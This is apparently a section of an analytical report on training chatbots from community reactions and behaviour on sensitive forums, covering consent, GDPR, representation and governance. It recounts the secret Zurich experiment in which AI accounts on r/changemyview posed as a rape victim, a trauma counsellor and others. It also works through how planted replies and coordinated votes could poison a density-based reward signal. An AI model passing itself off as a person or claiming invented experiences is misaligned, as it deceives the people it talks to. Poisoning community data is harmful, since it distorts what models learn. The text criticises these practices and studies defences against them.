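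The 48 rules were arbitrary so that the newcomer couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A record of the last ten discussions wasn't enough to learn them from, even when Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, replaced the newcomer. Agents did better with an added component that studied the others' messages and edited the newcomer's answer to match, though results varied widely with the type of rule.

These agents also copied habits that nobody enforced. If the rule required a particular symbol and one member happened to use another, the newcomer often adopted both. Wynn and colleagues then limited answers to 200 words and gave the other agents wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers copied these too, and with the strongest editing model, their accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

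The Meta chatbot made a similar mistake when it learned that "bye" often accompanies a heart. On a recovery forum, a model might copy members' slang and sign-offs along with their habit of never mentioning weights. But the comparison is limited because real norms of support usually have reasons that a model may already understand, no people took part in the experiment, and the agents' underlying models received no further training. The experiment doesn't show that self-distillation or ImplicitRM would fail in the same way.

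### Which communities produce enough reactions

Han and colleagues trained their reward model on 100,000 replies with hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, collecting that many takes about 100 million replies. If each of a forum's 200 members received five chatbot replies a week, the forum would collect about one heart a week, and even 500 would take almost ten years. Chang and colleagues cite research in which only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which would be two to six members of this forum. Randomised response at $\varepsilon = 1$ would also report a heart for 27% of the replies that got none, and these false hearts would far outnumber the real ones.

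Follow-up messages are much more common. If members responded to every chatbot reply, the same forum could collect 50,000 interactions in about a year, as many as Kleine Buening and colleagues used. But their data improved most of their models only slightly, and the forum would have to expose its members to an imperfect chatbot throughout that year. Adapting a model to one willing member might take only dozens of messages, but so far the evidence comes from simulated users.

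Learning from user reactions is also harder in small languages. A model that ranks replies in Santali little better than chance may also misread complaints in it, and people are unlikely to keep using a chatbot that answers them badly. These methods are better suited to languages like Hindi or Indonesian, which have few preference labels for their number of speakers, but in which models work well enough to attract millions of conversations.

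General-purpose chatbots already receive many questions about sensitive subjects, so their operators could learn from follow-ups about eating disorders without recruiting anyone to label replies. But they would also be learning from people who want help with fasting, so they would need clinicians to check that any rise in approval didn't come from giving those people what they asked for.

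## Consent, representation and manipulation when behaviour replaces answers

Inferring preferences from behaviour makes the most sense when asking people about them would do the most harm, because nobody has to read pairs of replies about relapse or disclose anything to a stranger. Gerard and Volkova defend their density-based method, DGRO, on roughly these grounds.

The argument holds for distress but not for consent. Members who label replies have at least been asked and can refuse, while those whose old posts and votes become training data may never hear about it. Gerard and Volkova seem to recognise this, because they also write that acceptance behaviour shouldn't count as endorsement or consent.

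Training on behaviour instead of answers can still involve disclosure. A member who describes a relapse discloses it to the people on her forum. Training on her post also exposes it to a developer and possibly, through traces in the finished model, to others.

### What a public post agrees to

People who post in public haven't agreed to every use of what they write. Someone who describes a binge on an open forum expects answers from people who have been through the same thing. She would probably be upset if her employer read it, even though anyone can. A platform's terms may permit training, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train on its content. But accepting the terms is weak consent when nobody can join the forum without doing so.

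In *Beyond the Individual*, Zent, Yong and colleagues (2025) held nine workshops to ask 64 members of online communities what they expect of researchers. The participants came from Wikipedia, r/AskHistorians, the health journaling site CaringBridge, and InTheRooms, where people recovering from addiction hold online meetings. All four communities opposed deception, though ethics boards widely accept it in studies that pose little risk to individuals.

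Their views on data collection were more conditional. CaringBridge participants worried that scraping, or copying posts in bulk, could make members less open about their health, and one participant wanted to know what the data was for. In the InTheRooms workshop, people's tolerance for a bot in recovery meetings depended on what it recorded, and they felt a meeting could still be confidential if the bot logged only certain words or behaviours. DGRO would probably not meet that standard, because it needs the full text of posts and replies.

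These communities already had experience with research and wanted to collaborate, so they may be more welcoming than most. The subreddits that banned the accounts used by He and colleagues probably would not have joined such a study.

### The undisclosed experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of machine-written comment:

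- **Generic** comments used only the text of the post.
- **Personalised** comments also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a language model guessed from their last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned** comments came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, to match the forum's style and "implicit norms".

The community-aligned model learned from an implicit signal, much like the methods in earlier sections. Its comments earned a delta 9% of the time, compared with 17% for generic comments, 18% for personalised ones and 3% for comments by people. Fine-tuning may not explain why it did worse than the generic and personalised comments, because those also drew on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Still, the result provides no evidence that imitating comments a forum has rewarded is the best way to earn deltas.

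The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the analysis excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. The results omit more than half of the posts, although the people who wrote them were also part of the experiment.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. In *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession or a history of trauma.

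The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but described the risks as minimal. The moderators replied that experiments of this kind affect communities as well as individuals, and they have the better argument. As Zent and colleagues point out, the rules behind ethics review protect individual research subjects and weren't designed to address effects on a wider community. A person who read one persuasive comment may have come to little harm, but if members must now wonder whether a survivor's story was written by a survivor, the whole forum is harmed, including members who never saw a machine-written comment.

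The researchers eventually decided not to publish their results, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The ethics committee said it would coordinate with communities before future experiments on them.

The moderators didn't object to every use of members' words. They contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's research on persuasion, which used a downloaded copy of the forum. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the team is happy to give researchers data, especially when they ask first, but won't accept the manipulation of members.

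A forum like this one might therefore accept a DGRO model being trained on its archived posts if the developer asked first, but it would not accept the model posting there without a label. Even a labelled model may claim a member's experiences, because it was trained to sound like a member. A chatbot on a recovery forum could claim to be three years into recovery, just as the machine-written candidate claimed to be a pharmacist.

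### Health data and the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can restrict the use of posts even when anyone can read them. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal someone's health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. This rule will often cover posts on an eating disorder forum. A post written under a username is still covered if somebody could reasonably work out who wrote it.

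One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public", which may include forum posts. It applies only to what people reveal about themselves, so it doesn't cover what a mother posts about her daughter's anorexia. It is also harder to apply to a forum that requires registration than to an open subreddit.

Reactions are even more doubtful. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who press "like" or "share" buttons on websites manifestly make that information public only if they knowingly chose beforehand to show it to an unlimited audience. Reddit doesn't normally show who cast a vote, so one member's voting record would be hard to fit under this exception. Vote totals without names raise fewer problems.

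A developer could instead rely on explicit consent, or on an exception for some scientific research. Explicit consent requires asking people, which implicit signals were meant to avoid, though being asked for permission to use old posts is much less distressing than judging 50 pairs of replies about relapse. People can also withdraw consent later. Deleting a post from a dataset is easy, but removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining.

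Guessing sensitive facts about people is a separate problem, even if every post used is public. The University of Zurich is subject to Swiss rather than EU rules, but it faced a similar objection. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that Blonski, the canton of Zurich's data protection commissioner, was concerned about possible violations from profiling Reddit users. DGRO doesn't profile individuals in this way, but a chatbot that learns from each member's messages, like some of those in the previous section, comes closer to doing so.

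### Languages whose speakers share the data

Even consent from every individual may not be enough when knowledge belongs to a group. A speaker of an Indigenous language might agree to let a developer use a recorded story that she has no right to share under her community's rules.

The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address this problem. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of data about them and have the authority to govern it. Those who work with the data have a responsibility to show how it supports the people concerned, and should judge harms and benefits by those people's values. The principles complement the earlier FAIR principles, which aim to make scientific data easy for researchers to find and reuse but don't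 settle who may decide on its reuse.

In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), the linguist Steven Bird criticises his own field for treating Indigenous languages as data that anyone can take. He argues that technologists who treat local knowledge as a commodity can weaken the people who hold authority over it, and so repeat some of what endangered the languages. He wants technologists to start from a community's own goals, which may have little to do with chatbots.

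This criticism applies especially to implicit signals. To collect preference pairs in a small language, a developer has to find speakers, who can ask what the pairs are for or turn the work down. But the developer can download a community's public posts and likes without contacting anyone. The resulting model might write the language more naturally than one trained on translated English, but the speakers would have had no say in whether the model should exist or who may sell it.

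CARE is harder to apply to an eating disorder forum, which has no elders or government to exercise authority. But forums do have shared rules, and some have moderators who already make decisions about research. Zent and colleagues cite r/EDAnonymous, one of the subreddits that He and colleagues studied, as a community whose moderators set their own rules for research.

### When 5% of members cast most of the votes

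Suppose a forum has 1,000 members. Fifty very active members each vote on 40 pairs of replies, with one frank and one gentle reply in each pair. The other 950 members each vote on one such pair. Of the active members, 80% prefer the gentle reply, while 70% of the others prefer the frank one.

| | Members | Members who prefer frank replies | Votes cast | Votes for frank replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
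| Very active | 50 | 10 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 665 | 950 | 665 |
| Total | 1,000 | 675 (67.5%) | 2,950 | 1,065 (36.1%) |

More than two thirds of the members prefer frank replies, but nearly two thirds of the votes favour gentle ones. The active 5% of members cast 68% of the votes. A reward model fitted to the members' preferences would score the frank reply about 0.73 points higher than the gentle one, while a model fitted to the votes would score it 0.57 points lower. Collecting another year of votes would make the second model's result look more certain without correcting it.

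Counting each member once would restore the 67.5%. But this requires a record of who voted for what, which outside researchers generally can't get and which may be sensitive. The platform could do the calculation and release only the totals.

DGRO can have the same problem without any votes, because it counts replies instead of people. If one member wrote 30 of the 150 accepted replies near a new post, she would supply a fifth of the reference points. A developer could cap the number of replies from each member or give less weight to replies from members who have written more. Either option would also reduce the influence of experienced members whose judgement others may value.

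Weighting the data cannot recover the views of people who left no record in it. Gerard and Volkova list silent readers and former members among those a model affects but doesn't learn from. On a support forum, silent readers may include the newest and most frightened people. Former members may have left because they recovered or because they disliked the replies they got. Moderators also have a large influence, because the posts they delete never enter the data. These gaps can grow over time, since members who see frank replies received poorly may stop writing them, leaving fewer in the next year's archive.

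Getting the majority right isn't enough either, since 32.5% of members in the example prefer gentle replies. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that averages hide this kind of disagreement, so a model can score well overall while regularly failing a minority. They add that datasets often drop examples people disagree on, which removes the best evidence that a minority exists. A forum could have each group score the kind of reply it prefers, gentle or frank, but only if someone first notices that there are two groups.

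### Coordinated votes and planted replies

Anyone who can change what a community appears to accept can also change what a model learns from it. On a small forum, this takes only a few accounts. If a reply counts as accepted once it has five more upvotes than downvotes, six people voting together can get almost any ignored reply into the training data and can often keep out one with modest support.

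DGRO's local density offers some protection, since a single odd reply among 150 barely changes it. The protection is weaker when the candidates' densities are close. In the earlier example, the warm reply about relapse had a density of 0.74 and the list of health advice had 0.22. Suppose a group plants replies that closely match the list, with a kernel value of 1.0 to it and 0.2 to the warm reply. The planted replies would have to make up about 40% of the neighbourhood, or 60 out of 150, before the list ranked higher. If the list had started at 0.70, eight would be enough.

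Because DGRO uses only replies to similar posts, a group that cares about one subject, such as a weight-loss drug, can concentrate its replies there. Even 60 replies, a tiny fraction of a forum with a million posts, could then affect the density signal. Using only similar posts made the signal more accurate in the Reddit tests, but it also makes the signal easier to manipulate.

A company with a product to sell would have an obvious motive to distort the signal, and so would either side of a war that wants a conflict forum's model to repeat its version of events. Members can also distort the signal without planning to, for example by following a link from another forum and voting as a crowd.

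Checks for new accounts, sudden bursts of votes and near-identical replies would catch clumsy attempts. The Zurich experiment suggests that careful ones are harder to spot. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments, and that the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. Reddit did remove many of the accounts, and only 13 of the 34 that Jaidka and Ahmed mention were still active when the moderators published their list. But the company said it hadn't known of the experiment until afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, so it had apparently removed accounts without realising they were connected.

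The experiment was meant to measure persuasion, but it also contaminated the forum's record of which comments changed members' minds. A developer who later trained a model on comments that earned deltas in those months could have included the researchers' machine-written comments as if members had written them. Developers can remove these comments because the moderators published the account names, but no such list exists for campaigns that remain secret.

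### The limits that DGRO's creators set

In their abstract, Gerard and Volkova call DGRO a practical alternative for communities without suitable labels. Later in the paper they are more cautious, writing that without explicit governance, community consent and a way to seek redress, it should serve as "an analytical instrument rather than a deployment-ready alignment strategy". They also rule it out as a general or platform-wide method, because it could entrench dominant norms and hide disagreement.

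They consider DGRO best suited to stable communities with established norms, enough text to estimate density, and values that fit the model's purpose. They say explicit human supervision remains necessary for communities that are small, polarised or changing quickly, or that have harmful norms.

These conditions exclude many of the communities that motivated the method. A forum with 200 members is too small, and a language with few speakers online may have too little text. Conflict forums are likely to be polarised, and an eating disorder community may have harmful norms alongside supportive ones. The large eating disorder communities on Reddit have enough posts, but someone still has to decide which of their norms a model should learn. DGRO could help researchers study such communities, for instance by finding kinds of reply that members accept in one situation but not another. This is much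 less risky because no member receives a reply from the model.

Gerard and Volkova say that anyone deploying a model should, at a minimum, be open about how they use community data, provide ways to give feedback and opt out where feasible, monitor for changes over time, and have human oversight where the stakes are high. A developer should also consult the people affected before deploying a model on a mental health forum.

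### Opt-outs, filters and outside safety limits

An opt-out helps only people who know about it, so it does nothing for a member who left three years ago. It also doesn't count as consent under the GDPR, because silence isn't agreement under that law. An opt-in would be fairer to members but would leave less data, and the people who agree may differ from those who don't.

Opt-outs can therefore make representation worse. In the forum of 1,000, suppose half of those who prefer frank replies opt out, perhaps because their posts are more revealing, but only a tenth of those who prefer gentle replies do. Even if the developer counts each remaining member once, the share who prefer frank replies falls from 67.5% to about 54%. The developer should still respect the opt-outs, but could use a short anonymous poll to check whether the remaining data misrepresents the members, without asking anyone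 to read replies about relapse.

Filtering can remove known bots, personal details and dangerous advice before training. But a filter chosen by an outsider can also remove legitimate speech, as the toxicity classifier did with African American English. Members and clinicians would have to check what a filter removes as well as what it leaves in.

The limits on dangerous replies should come from outside the acceptance signal, because a reply can be both authentic and harmful. Bao and colleagues recommend making such limits hard constraints, since a weighted sum lets a high score on one value offset a serious violation of another. Suppose one reply scores 10 for fitting the forum and 2 for safety, while another scores 5 for fit and 6 for safety. An equally weighted average favours the first reply, 6 to 5.5, but requiring a safety score of at least 5 rules it out.

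Clinicians would set that minimum, which gives outsiders power over what a community's model may tell its members. This is uncomfortable for a forum whose members feel that professionals have failed them. That power seems justified for advice that could kill someone, but much less so for tone.

### Who gets to refuse

Most of these safeguards still leave the developer in control. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that communities should have more of that control. A few companies decide what counts as helpful or harmful, and their models spread those judgements so widely that they come to seem normal. Peter and Devlin think that collecting training data from a more varied group of people doesn't change this if the same companies still decide how to use it.

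One proposal is to make alignment specific to a context, allow conflicting views to coexist, and involve the people affected. For an eating disorder forum, a developer would state the model's purpose and whose preferences it follows, and would keep frank and gentle styles available instead of averaging them. Members would have a say in the finished model as well as its data. This is technically feasible because communities can adapt models whose weights are openly available. A forum could, for example, keep its archive, rent computing power, and not license the model to anyone.

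The forum would need people to run all this, and most of them would be volunteers. Peter and Devlin warn of "participation-washing", a term from earlier work for projects that look inclusive but use people's cheap or free labour without giving them real influence. They cite an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped to write principles for Anthropic's models. The company acknowledged that the public's principles overlapped little with its own, but according to Peter and Devlin it adopted only one of the public's principles in later models.

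Inferring preferences from behaviour can be an even purer case of people doing work without having a say in how it is used. Members of a support forum write replies, vote and moderate to help one another. A developer who trains on the results benefits from years of that work without having to consult anyone, even as a formality.

Zent and colleagues found that communities would often accept research if it gave something back, such as better answers or help for newcomers. Under their framework, researchers should follow a community's rules, protect its resources, return value to it and learn its norms, and should do most of the work involved. They designed the framework for well-meaning projects that share a community's values, and say it is less suited to real conflict.

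In a real conflict, the community's ability to refuse is what matters. The moderators of r/changemyview would have refused the Zurich experiment, but nobody asked them until it was over. A forum that controls its archive and decides who may post can refuse in advance, or withdraw a chatbot that members dislike. Members of a large commercial platform have much weaker control, because the company can license their posts even if they refuse. Moderators shouldn't make the decision alone, since they already shape what the data contains. In the example forum, a ballot with one vote per member would give the 950 quieter members the majority they lacked in the votes on replies.
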